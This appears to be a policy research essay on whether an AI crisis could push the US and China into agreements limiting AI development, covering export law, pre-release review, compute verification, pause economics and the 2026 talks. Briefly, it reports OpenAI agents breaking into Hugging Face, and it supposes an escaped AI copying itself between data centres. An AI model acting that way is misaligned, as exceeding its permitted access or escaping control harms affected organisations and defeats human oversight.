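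The legal basis is shakier. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the government was newly applying export law to an AI model itself, rather than its weights or source code, and to remote access to a model. The Commerce Department had said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the internet was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that some legislators thought it lacked that power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

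The order's bigger limitation for an agreement on AI development is that it controlled who could use two finished models but did not forbid Anthropic to train their successors. Export law can make training harder by keeping foreign employees away from a model, but a company could continue with American staff and computers. Kennedy could stop an explosion before it happened, whereas this order took effect after Anthropic had built and released the models.

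### The voluntary framework

Ten days before the order, President Trump had signed *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), which set up a voluntary arrangement for the government to examine advanced models before their release. According to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026), officials can have access for up to 30 days beforehand. The executive order says it does not authorise "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Just Security argues that Trump could not have imposed such a requirement without a law from Congress, and that the courts would quickly have stopped any attempt.

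In practice, companies have been doing what the government asks. When OpenAI was ready to launch GPT-5.6 on 26 June, it released the model only to a small group of partners at the government's request. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved a wider launch. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress), also by Conner, concludes that the arrangement is voluntary in name only, because OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models.

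This gives the government more control over releases than the text of the executive order suggests. The government also gets a good deal of information, but only about companies that take part. LawAI, an institute that studies AI law, doesn't think that is enough. Its Mackenzie Arnold has called for mandatory reporting of incidents, powers to investigate them, and more visibility into the models that companies use internally.

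Pressure of this kind is a poor basis for a promise to China. A company might defy the government, betting that it would not carry out its threats, or the next president might lose interest. The rules are also secret. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) reports that the administration finished the framework in early August but did not publish it, and that the campaign group Protect Democracy is suing for information about it. The US government could show China the rules privately, but Chinese officials might still doubt whether the companies would obey a rule that seriously hurt their interests.

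Congress could fix much of this. The Center for American Progress mentions two recent bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts. Congress gave the government broad new surveillance powers within about six weeks of the September 11 attacks, so it might also act quickly after a severe AI shock if a draft law was ready. A law that let the government halt training as well as block releases would bring its power much closer to Kennedy's.

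### Anthropic in court

The longest legal fight between the American government and an AI company has been over the government's demand for fewer restrictions on its use of AI. Early in 2026 the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's Claude for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued.

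The courts reached opposite results because they were considering two designations, each made under a different law (Anthropic's appeal brief, 2026). A federal court in California suspended one designation in March and ruled in August that it was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. The federal appeals court in Washington was considering the other, and the government told that court that the two were "distinct agency actions" (MLex, *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation*, 2026). On 25 September the appeals court upheld the designation before it by two votes to one. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case in October.

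Neither designation concerned a limit on what Anthropic may build, so the rulings don't settle whether a president could impose one. They do show that a company can resist for months. More than six months after the dispute began, the government had won in one court and lost in another. If a president promised China a pause and a company challenged it, a single judge could suspend the American side of the agreement while the case went on. The appeals court's decision gives some reason to expect that judges would defer to the president more readily after a disaster.

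### The request about cryptography

In December 2026, a dispute over code-breaking research showed how much the government relies on companies to report what they find. While testing unreleased models, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI had separately discovered mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement on 5 December that they had promptly reported the weaknesses to the government and that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public.

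The New York Times had reported two days earlier that the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the American government, had asked both companies to pause this research. According to Faisal's (2026) summary, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, the agency wanted any further work confined to a small team that coordinated with it. VandeHei also reports a request to pause, but says it is unclear whether all the companies agreed. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China might steal the work.

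Nobody has publicly confirmed a pause. The joint statement describes tighter security and restricted access to the findings, and it endorses the view that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. On 8 December, the NSA disputed the reports, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026).

If the reports are right, this is the nearest the American government has come to stopping a line of AI research, and it only asked the companies to cooperate. They may well have done so, since they had brought the problem to the government themselves. But outsiders in Washington can't tell whether they did, and Chinese officials would find it even harder to tell. In 1946, by contrast, Congress made unauthorised disclosure of atomic secrets a serious crime, punishable by death in the worst cases.

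### What Beijing can order

The Chinese government can, to a large extent, tell its companies what to do. In November 2020, regulators halted the financial company Ant Group's initial public offering, which would have been the largest in history, two days before trading was due to begin. Since August 2023, Chinese companies that offer generative AI to the public have had to follow special rules, which require many of them to complete a security assessment and registration. These rules don't cover models that a company only develops or uses internally, so the Chinese government, too, may know less about unreleased models than about public ones.

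The Chinese government's orders aren't always obeyed either. In 2021 it banned Bitcoin mining, which uses warehouses full of computers. Cambridge University estimated that China's share of the world's mining fell to zero that July but was back up to about a fifth by September, apparently because miners had started operating in secret. Training a leading AI model would be harder to hide, because it takes a large number of advanced chips working together, but local officials might be tempted to protect a valuable company.

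On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. Companies would need permission to deploy restricted models overseas, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). But foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites, apps and programming interfaces. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance.

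The draft is in one way the opposite of the American order of June, which treated remote access as an export. But like that order, it covers what leaves the country and does not limit what developers may train at home. It would also exempt technology that is already public and put new open-source exports through a simpler licensing process.

The licensing requirement is milder than some people expected. In *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, Uren (2026) predicted in July that the "golden age" of highly capable open-weight releases was ending, because the Chinese government would not want dangerous models with easily removed safeguards to be available to everyone. But Beijing also gains from these releases. It has presented AI as a global public good, and a manager at the Chinese developer Z.ai has said that openness helps the company win users abroad. The requirement would at least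 let officials refuse a release, which could matter a great deal after a shock.

### Why published models escape both governments

Even a government that can block the release of an open-weight model can't undo the release afterwards. Copies may be on thousands of computers in dozens of countries, and a pause agreed in Washington and Beijing would not delete them. Users can also get round the model's safeguards (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, *Beyond the Binary*, 2025).

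The American government similarly tried to keep nuclear knowledge from spreading. In March 1979 it got a court order to stop a magazine, The Progressive, from printing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. It dropped the case that September, after a newspaper published similar information. Publication probably did little harm, because readers still lacked the plutonium to build a bomb. Many companies, by contrast, rent out the computers needed to run an AI model.

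American law makes it harder for the government to act even before a model's weights are published. *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) argues that recent Supreme Court rulings leave the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models. Courts might also treat a model's weights as speech protected by the First Amendment. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) finds this unclear and recommends that any licensing system include protections for speech in case they do. The voluntary review of new models apparently leaves out open-weight ones, and Tech Policy Press wants the government to close that gap.

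Banning these models would also make some attacks harder to investigate. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face tried to investigate with leading American models, but their safeguards mistook the records of the attack for a new attack and blocked the work. Hugging Face instead used GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai, and went through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours.

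This problem is limited because a published model stays roughly as capable as it was on release, apart from what users can add by retraining it or giving it better tools. Uren cites an estimate from AISI, the British testing institute, that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best models. If both governments had stopped all new training that July, anyone could still have used a model about as good as the best ones of the previous winter or early spring. A gang might be able to use such a model to attack hospitals. But its availability would matter less for an agreement meant to prevent superintelligence, because building much more capable models would still take a great deal of computing power.

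Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, likewise argues that controls can still work at certain chokepoints. Large data centres are the obvious chokepoint, but countries outside an agreement could build their own. Finke notes that the quickest-built data centre for leading AI models took about four months, and that the fastest planned gigawatt-scale one would take twelve. A gigawatt is roughly the output of a nuclear reactor. The United States and China would therefore have about a year to persuade other countries to join or to keep the necessary chips from them.

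### The chemical industry's example

The best counterargument is that governments have bound private industry before. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, bans an entire class of weapons even though private companies own most of the world's chemical plants. Each member country must pass laws applying the ban to everyone on its territory. Companies that make or use certain chemicals must declare them, and international inspectors visit some of the plants.

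Thiodiglycol is used in inks and is also an ingredient of mustard gas. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a plant that makes more than a tonne of it a year has to declare this to its government, which passes the information to the convention's headquarters in The Hague. If the plant makes more than ten tonnes, inspectors may visit to check that it is doing what it declared. Companies can protect trade secrets by negotiating what the inspectors see.

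This arrangement took 20 years to build. A working group in Geneva began discussing the convention in 1980, and governments signed it in January 1993. The US Senate approved it in April 1997 by 74 votes to 26, with 28 conditions. In October 1998 Congress passed the law that applied it to American companies. That law lets a company insist on a search warrant and lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds. Inspectors first visited those companies in 2000. If governments began discussing an AI agreement in January 2027 and took as long, inspectors would first visit American data centres in 2047.

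Much of the delay was unrelated to private ownership. The superpowers spent years arguing about inspections of their own weapons sites, and the Senate took more than four years to approve the finished treaty. An AI agreement would also involve fewer companies, since three American companies have a clear lead in advanced AI, whereas the convention covers thousands of chemical plants.

A shock can speed up domestic legislation and ratification when a treaty has already been negotiated. On 20 March 1995, the Aum Shinrikyo cult released sarin, a nerve gas it had made itself, on the Tokyo subway. Japan had signed the Chemical Weapons Convention two years earlier but had not ratified it. Within three weeks of the attack, Japan passed a law banning private production of chemical weapons, and it ratified the convention that September.

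The larger obstacle is that limiting advanced AI would require companies and governments to give up more than banning chemical weapons did. Trager (2022) argues in *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies* that chemical and biological weapons were easier to control because some powerful countries thought they had more effective weapons. Chemical companies didn't depend on nerve gas for their income, and their American trade association campaigned for the Chemical Weapons Convention. A limit on advanced AI would restrict the main product that OpenAI and Anthropic sell, which both governments expect to make their countries stronger.

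Some developers might accept a limit if it also stopped their competitors. In its statement protesting the June order, Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process set out in law. Accepting a halt to training would go much further, but the chemical companies also spent years working with negotiators before they supported inspections of their own plants.

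## Whether workable measures would be ready

Even if both governments could make their AI developers stop training, they would still have to agree on exactly what to stop and how each would check on the other. In October 1962, Kennedy and Khrushchev had earlier work to draw on. Their diplomats had been arguing about test bans for four years, and both governments had already proposed a version of the hotline.

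### The hotline

The United States proposed faster communication between heads of government in April 1962, and the Soviet Union proposed it in July. Neither proposal produced an agreement, because each was a small part of a plan for general disarmament. The Soviet Union would not separate its version from the rest of its plan, according to Atomic Archive's *Hot Line Agreement (1963)*.

On 12 December 1962, after the Cuban missile crisis, the United States gave the disarmament conference in Geneva a list of measures that governments could adopt together or one at a time, including a direct communications link between Washington and Moscow. The Soviet Union accepted the link on 5 April 1963, according to the Stanley Center (2020). The idea predated the crisis, but the crisis gave both governments a reason to agree on it without waiting for a wider disarmament agreement.

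The hotline used ordinary technology. The technical annex, reproduced in The Aerospace Corporation's *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963), describes a telegraph cable from Washington through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki to Moscow. A radio circuit through Tangier carried service messages and served as a backup. Each government gave the other four sets of its own teleprinters so that each could write in its own language. The Soviet Union paid for the cable from Moscow to Helsinki, the United States paid for the cable from Washington to London, and they split the cost of the rest.

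Encryption was more delicate, because neither country wanted to show the other its cipher machines. Crypto Museum's *Washington-Moscow Hotline* explains that they used a Norwegian machine, the ETCRRM, whose design was about ten years old. It combined each character of a message with a random character from a punched tape, and the receiver used an identical tape to recover the message. Nobody can break such a cipher if the tape is truly random and never reused. The security came from the tapes, so sharing the machine revealed no secrets. Each country made the tapes for the messages it sent, and its embassy delivered copies to the other side.

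The hotline opened ten weeks after the two countries signed the agreement. It was secure against spies, but accidents could still damage it, as when a Finnish farmer cut the cable with a bulldozer.

### Two drafts of a test ban

On 27 August 1962, seven weeks before the Cuban missile crisis, the United States and Britain presented two draft treaties in Geneva. One would ban all nuclear tests, and the other would ban tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space but allow them underground. Kennedy and Macmillan said in their *Joint Statement With Prime Minister Macmillan on Nuclear Testing* (1962) that they strongly preferred the full ban but would accept the partial one, which could be "effectively verified without on-site inspections".

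The American delegate told the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee that the partial draft covered the tests "the control of which we can both agree upon now". This was too optimistic, as the Soviet delegate rejected both drafts the same day and called the partial ban an attempt to legalise underground testing, according to Papers Past's *Russia Rejects Western Test Ban Proposals*. A year later, the Soviet Union signed a treaty covering the same three environments after only 12 days of talks, according to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*.

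Each side could check compliance with most of the partial ban from outside the other's territory, using what diplomats call national means of detection. These included collecting radioactive debris, using sensitive barometers to pick up the pressure wave from a large explosion thousands of miles away, and using underwater microphones to detect explosions in the oceans. Tests in space were harder to detect. The United States launched its first two Vela satellites to watch for them about a week after the treaty took effect in October 1963.

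### Why the full ban was not ready

In the summer of 1958, scientists from both sides met in Geneva and proposed a worldwide detection system of about 180 monitoring posts, whose international staff could call for inspections of suspicious events. On 21 August they announced that such a system was technically feasible.

Small underground explosions were difficult to distinguish from earthquakes. Earthquakes become roughly ten times as common with each one-point drop in magnitude, so smaller tests had to be distinguished from many more natural tremors. The new American data cast doubt on the network, and in 1959 the physicist Albert Latter also calculated that a bomb exploded inside a large cavity would shake the ground far less than one packed tightly in rock.

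The Americans would not accept a full test ban without inspections, a former negotiator recalled in an ADST oral history (2016). The Soviet Union wanted to negotiate the treaty first and verification afterwards, according to the Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*. The three-power talks broke up in January 1962 after 353 meetings, according to *Time*.

The Soviet Union offered three inspections a year, and the United States demanded seven. To see how much that gap mattered, suppose instruments recorded 70 suspicious tremors a year in the Soviet Union (an invented figure), and inspectors chose at random which ones to investigate and always recognised a test site.

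| Secret tests among the 70 tremors | Chance that 3 inspections find one | Chance that 7 inspections find one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 10% |
| 10 | 37% | 68% |

Seven inspections would have made a long series of secret tests risky, but neither three nor seven would have reliably caught an isolated test. Real inspectors would have caught more by going to the most suspicious places first. The two sides also hadn't agreed on how large an area inspectors could search or who would be on the teams, so compromising on five inspections would not have produced a treaty.

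### What is ready for AI

Two surveys examine how governments could check compliance with an agreement on AI. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) estimate how long each method would take to design and put in place, assuming governments are as determined as the United States was after the September 11 attacks. They have low confidence in most of the estimates. Baker and colleagues describe six "layers" of verification: security features in chips, devices that read the traffic between chips, sensors that measure things such as power use, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and spying.

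The table below lists the measures roughly from most to least ready. The first two need no new technology, and the times given for the others come from Scher and Thiergart.

| Measure | What it would show | What it would miss | Time to build |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident notification | What a government chooses to report | Incidents it hides or hasn't noticed | Ready |
| Exchange of testing methods | How the other side looks for dangers | Whether it tests its real models that way | Ready |
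| Reporting of large computing clusters | Where declared chips are and who owns them | Undeclared sites | Under 1 year |
| Inspectors counting chips | Whether declared chips are still there | Undeclared chips, and what the chips compute | Under 1 year |
| Limits on connections between groups of chips | That the groups can't easily train one large model together | Training methods that need little communication | Under 1 year |
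| Chips that report their location | Roughly where each chip is | Chips that are offline or have had their keys stolen | 2–4 years |
| Re-running samples of declared work | Whether the chips did what their owner says | Chip time that nobody has accounted for | 1–5 years |
| Tamper-proof monitoring devices beside the chips | Whether the chips are breaking the rules | Chips without a device | 2–5 years |

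Better AI tools may have shortened some of the software work since 2024. But governments would still have to manufacture the hardware, and Scher and Thiergart expect new chips to take more than a year to replace a large share of the old ones.

Incident notification is the furthest along, since the United States and China have already agreed on a channel for it. Exchanging testing methods would also be fairly easy, because a government can describe how it tests whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon without handing over the model. But the other government would have no proof that the model tested was the one in use. Scher and Thiergart suggest running the tested model and the model in use in a sealed part of the chip that could prove they were identical. They consider this nearly solved in theory but doubt that existing chips would resist an attack by a determined state.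 The tests themselves are also immature.

### Finding the chips

Governments could count new chips at the factories that make them. According to Scher and Thiergart, fewer than 20 factories produce the most advanced AI chips. Chips already in use would be harder to count, because there are millions of them and nobody has kept a central record. Satellite images can reveal a new data centre but probably not whether it holds AI chips. Power use is another clue, since 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips need about 130 megawatts, but a government could hide it by generating its own electricity, and the reactors on some aircraft carriers are powerful enough to supply that much.

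A chip could also help to prove where it is. Suppose a server in Singapore sends a chip a message and gets a reply ten milliseconds later. Light travels 3,000 kilometres in that time, and the signal had to go there and back, so the chip must be within 1,500 kilometres of Singapore. The chip signs its reply with a secret key, which shows that no other machine replied in its place. But a state that extracted the key could move the chip elsewhere and leave an ordinary computer near Singapore to reply for it.

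Baker and colleagues point out that a cheating government would look for the weakest part of the system. Even excellent checks on declared data centres would do little good if others were easy to hide. Whistleblowers might reveal a hidden site, and a programme to protect and reward them needs no new technology. How well it worked would depend on how many people knew about the site and how loyal they were.

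### Checking what a cluster computes

Knowing where the chips are doesn't show what they are doing. Training a new model and running an old one both consist of basic arithmetic. The two often draw power in different patterns, but Scher and Thiergart think a government could disguise training by making it, for example, 20 percent slower.

Limiting the connections between chips would be harder to get around. During training, thousands of chips must constantly exchange large amounts of data about how to adjust the model, but a few dozen chips can answer users' questions on their own and send out little more than text. Inspectors could therefore divide a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, allow only slow connections between the groups, and install cameras to check that nobody rewired them. They could do this without seeing any code. However, the limits would interfere with legitimate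 work on images and video, and developers are getting better at training models over slow connections.

Re-running parts of the training would give a more complete answer. A developer would keep a record of the training run, including copies of the model at various stages. Inspectors would choose some short segments, repeat the calculations and check that the results matched. If 5 percent of the segments were false, checking 60 at random would expose at least one of them about 95 percent of the time. Inspectors could make many more checks than the three or seven visits to suspicious tremors, because repeating a calculation is much easier than sending people to Siberia.

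It would be hard to find a place to repeat it, because the record would contain the model, which might be one of the country's most valuable secrets. Scher and Thiergart propose a data centre that both sides trust not to leak, which they think would take one to six years to set up. The Norwegian cipher machine solved a similar problem in 1963, but it was a simple device whose security didn't depend on who had built it. An AI data centre contains very complicated chips, and either side might suspect the other of tampering with them.

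Baker and colleagues expect states to be able to get round the chip-based and device-based layers until researchers make substantial progress. Scher and Thiergart are more optimistic about the near term because access can often make up for missing technology. For example, inspectors could read the code. That is true, but Coe and Vaynman's work on arms control suggests that rivals are least likely to grant this kind of access. The measure that was ready to adopt in 1963 needed no access, whereas the AI checks that are ready and would reveal the most are also the most intrusive.

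A training run also leaves no equivalent of radioactive debris for another country to collect. Fujimoto and Benz write that the time for AI arms control "may not be now" and suggest confidence-building measures as an alternative.

### Why a pause gets harder to check

Even a pause that governments could check at first might become too difficult to check later. Gan's estimate that a pause could last almost 19 months starts with a country six months behind the leader. If that country secretly resumed work on the first day of the pause, it would need 12 months to catch up. It would need more than six because most of its progress had come from learning what the leader was doing, and it would have less to learn from the leader as it got closer.

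Both countries' computing power doubles every six months during the pause, so the later the follower starts cheating, the less time the leader has to notice and respond.

Gan then assumes that keeping the pause is worth 2.5 to each country, getting away with cheating is worth 3.2, and an open race is worth 1. A country caught cheating in time ends up in the open race. If *p* is the chance of being caught in time, cheating is worth *p* + 3.2(1 − *p*). This is no more than 2.5 when *p* is at least 0.32, so a 32 percent chance of being caught in time is enough to deter cheating. But when the follower needs only half as long to catch up, monitoring has to be twice as intensive to give the same chance, and it costs twice as much.

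| Months into the pause | Months the follower needs to catch up | Value of the pause after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.70 |

After 18.9 months, the last figure falls below 1 and both countries would rather race than continue the pause. The limit would be 10.9 months if the leader needed two months to restart its own programme, and also if computing power doubled every three months. If the agreement also committed both countries to the same safety research, and they could verify it, the pause would be worth more and could last 25.5 months. If the two countries had equal computing power but one was still six months behind, they could not sustain a pause unless monitoring became cheaper.

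Gan chose the values behind these dates for illustration, so the dates are not forecasts. Gan also says that no evidence guides the values for survival and control. The standard of deterrence is low too, because a country that cheated would succeed about two times in three. A government that thought a rival's superintelligence could destroy it would want cheating to fail much more often.

The dates are less convincing than the general point that a pause becomes easier to break as chips accumulate, even if neither country's models improve. An agreement that also limited the number of new chips would slow this down, which makes counting chips at the factory more useful than it might seem. If two governments agreed on a pause after a shock and only then started building a trusted data centre, the pause could collapse before the data centre was ready, so they would have to begin with inspectors.

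### How an agreement would end

Governments may be more willing to sign an agreement if they know how to leave it. The 1963 test ban lets a country withdraw with three months' notice if it decides that "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the 1991 START treaty use almost the same words. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, but many other members still don't recognise that withdrawal.

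Finke looked at how such treaties end and found that none lists specific conditions under which the whole treaty would lapse. This omission matters more for AI than it did for nuclear tests. Nobody expected fallout to become harmless, but many people who want to restrict AI hope that researchers will make it safe, and would then want its benefits.

Finke considers a limit on the computing power that anyone may use to train a model. Such a limit would slow AI development without stopping it, because developers would keep finding more efficient methods. The conditions for raising the limit would be hard to set. A council of experts could decide when to raise it, but governments might not accept its judgment. A few years without AI accidents would be weak evidence that more powerful systems were safe, and someone who wanted to keep the limit could cause an accident on purpose.

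Finke proposes postponing the decision. The limit would apply immediately and last five years, while a new international organisation drew up conditions for relaxing it. These would have to cover AI systems that escape control, catastrophic misuse and severe damage to society. If the governments couldn't agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. If extraordinary events occurred, any country could leave with four months' notice.

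This would suit governments that were frightened enough to act but still disagreed about the danger, because they could sign before they agreed. But five years is a long time by Gan's estimates. The two papers assume different restrictions, so their figures aren't directly comparable, but the notice period illustrates the problem. Four months' warning would be plenty at the start of Gan's pause, when a follower needs a year to catch up, but after two years it would leave the leader with less than two months to spare.

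### Whether the ready measures would address the danger

Kingdon's account of policy windows suggests that after an AI shock, governments would turn first to measures that were already prepared, such as incident notification, shared testing methods and perhaps a register of large data centres. How much these measures would help depends on the shock.

After an AI error in a military standoff, notification would address the danger directly, as the hotline addressed slow messages. If an AI system had escaped and was copying itself between data centres, governments would know from a register which ones to isolate. But neither measure would do much about a sudden leap in one country's capabilities. China might learn from a notification that an American company had built a model able to break into Chinese military networks, but the company would still have the model. The surveys offer even less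 help against a gang with an open-weight model, because they mostly cover activities that use thousands of chips.

More ambitious checks could miss the danger too. Baker and colleagues stress that governments might perfectly verify compliance with a technical rule that didn't make anyone safer. For example, a limit on the size of training runs is relatively easy to define, but Scher and Thiergart expect size to become a worse guide to danger as developers learn to do more with less computing power.

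Governments may reject a measure even when it is ready, as the Soviet delegate did with the partial test ban in August 1962. But the partial ban was available the next summer only because the United States and Britain had written it as a fallback while asking for a comprehensive ban. Governments could do the same for AI by drafting one agreement that limits training and a weaker one that requires only notification and a register of data centres. The weaker draft would be more likely to succeed, but it might reduce the pressure on governments to sign the stronger one, as critics say the partial test ban did.

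Writing both drafts might take a few months, but the equipment for checking the stronger one would take two to five years to build. Kennedy and Khrushchev had less than thirteen months in office together after the missile crisis. If leaders had the same amount of time after an AI crisis, the equipment could be ready only if work on it had started before the crisis.

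## Whether the 2026 US–China talks show an AI shock producing agreement

In September 2026, the United States and China chose incident notification, the measure that was most ready for an AI agreement. Less than six months earlier, officials had become alarmed at a new American model's ability to find flaws in software. This sequence resembles, on a smaller scale, the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 and the agreements that followed in 1963, though the two governments had begun talking about AI well before the alarm and their presidents had other reasons to announce an agreement.

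### The talks of 2024

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping announced an official channel for discussing AI in November 2023, according to Brookings' *A roadmap for a US-China AI dialogue*. Officials first met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Chinese side wanted the United Nations to be the main forum for governing AI, according to the official account on gov.cn. The meeting ended without decisions or a joint statement, as China-US Focus reported.

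The two sides went to Geneva with different aims. According to Singer's *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (2026), the Americans brought technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks, while China sent foreign policy experts who wanted the United States to lift its export controls. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* gives a more favourable account of the Chinese delegation. In its account, Beijing saw the talks partly as a way to steady the whole relationship, as it had seen earlier climate talks, whereas Washington saw them as specialised work on managing risk.

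On 16 November 2024 Biden and Xi met in Lima and agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement was a statement of principle with no verification, and neither government had planned to give that decision to a machine. But no AI shock came before the agreement, so the two countries had already shown they could reach a modest agreement on AI without one.

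### From the Mythos alarm to the Washington summit

In early April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave it only to selected organisations, so that they could repair important software before attackers had a similar model. Singer writes that Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 found flaws that experts had missed for decades. Treasury secretary Scott Bessent warned that attackers could use AI against American banks on a large scale, and urged the banks to prepare. This was an AI shock caused by a leap in capability, but a mild one, because people feared what someone might do with such a model later.

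Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May. Bessent called the planned talks on AI one of the visit's three most important achievements, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. He said they would aim at "halting proliferation of powerful AI models" to non-state actors and could start within four to eight weeks. On 19 May the Chinese foreign ministry confirmed that the two governments would hold a dialogue, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

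The talks seem to have started later than Bessent expected. In mid-July, *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) still referred to a "proposed" dialogue. MacCarthy and Schonander wanted it to be a modest exchange of technical practices that excluded export controls and open-source policy.

On 20 September Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York for trade talks. They also discussed AI, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Bessent focused that weekend on creating the incident channel.

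*Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) reports that American officials announced plans for the channel before the presidents met. The presidents mostly approved what their officials had prepared, whereas Kennedy and Khrushchev had raised arms control themselves in the letters that ended the missile crisis. When Xi and Trump met at the White House on 24 September, Xi urged safeguards to keep AI under human control and Trump resisted new curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026).

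### What the two governments agreed in September

Each government published its own summary of the results. The White House published the American summary as *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes its passage on AI. The Chinese summary appeared in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

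| | White House, 25 September | Chinese government, 26 September |
|---|---|---|
| The talks | The countries "established the U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | The sides "agree on the establishment of the China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Subject | "risks and benefits related to SI" | "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incident channel | Agreed to establish one "for SI incidents" | Agree to establish one "for AI incidents" |

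"Super intelligence" is the name Trump prefers for AI, and in these documents it doesn't mean AI that far surpasses people. According to the White House, both sides agreed to use the term, but the Chinese government didn't use it in its summary. The difference in wording is harmless as long as the two sides are only talking, but it could cause trouble if they had to decide whether the channel covered, say, a fairly simple trading program that had crashed a stock market.

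In September the two governments agreed to set up a channel but did not open one. They accepted no limit on what their developers may build, and neither government's summary mentions verification or a duty to report any particular kind of incident. The Chinese government listed AI seventh of eight results.

Associated Press, in ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), reported that the summit had produced no major breakthroughs, and that the two militaries separately planned to sign a memorandum on crisis communication. In an accident like the one Ruhl imagined in the South China Sea, that memorandum could matter more than the AI channel, because the militaries would be the first to need an explanation.

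### Shenzhen

Bessent described the dialogue in more detail in a speech on 10 November. He wanted it to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" and expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The Chinese summary had not mentioned testing.

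Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi repeated his call to keep AI under human control but mentions no agreement on military AI.

The next day Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", according to the Reuters report in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The governments have published no joint text, so this is only Bessent's account of what the presidents said to each other.

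Bessent's account also leaves the scope of the understanding unclear, because he referred both to "any military decisions" and, more narrowly, to "major military actions". Some warships already have guns that can fire at an incoming missile without a person's approval. The broad wording would forbid this, but the narrow wording probably wouldn't. On 28 November, Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the understanding would work. If China confirmed the understanding, it would extend the 2024 accord from nuclear weapons to other uses of force, but there would still be no way to check compliance.

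Neither government seems to have announced a separate session of the AI dialogue in November. Bessent had said the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, so the two governments may count that meeting as the promised exchange. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### Whether the Mythos alarm caused the talks

The best evidence that an AI shock produced agreement is that the same official, Bessent, warned the banks in the spring, said in May that the talks would keep powerful models away from non-state actors, and pushed for the incident channel in September. The concerns behind his warning to the banks were probably connected to his later actions.

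Just before the May summit, the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a leading Chinese foreign policy think tank, cited Mythos in an essay as an example of how fast AI was advancing. It argued that only China and the United States could lead the world towards effective governance of AI. But the essay was not official policy. When Guo Jiakun, the foreign ministry spokesman, announced the dialogue, he said only that two leading AI powers needed to work together on developing and governing the technology. Neither government has named Mythos in its published statements as the reason for the dialogue or the channel.

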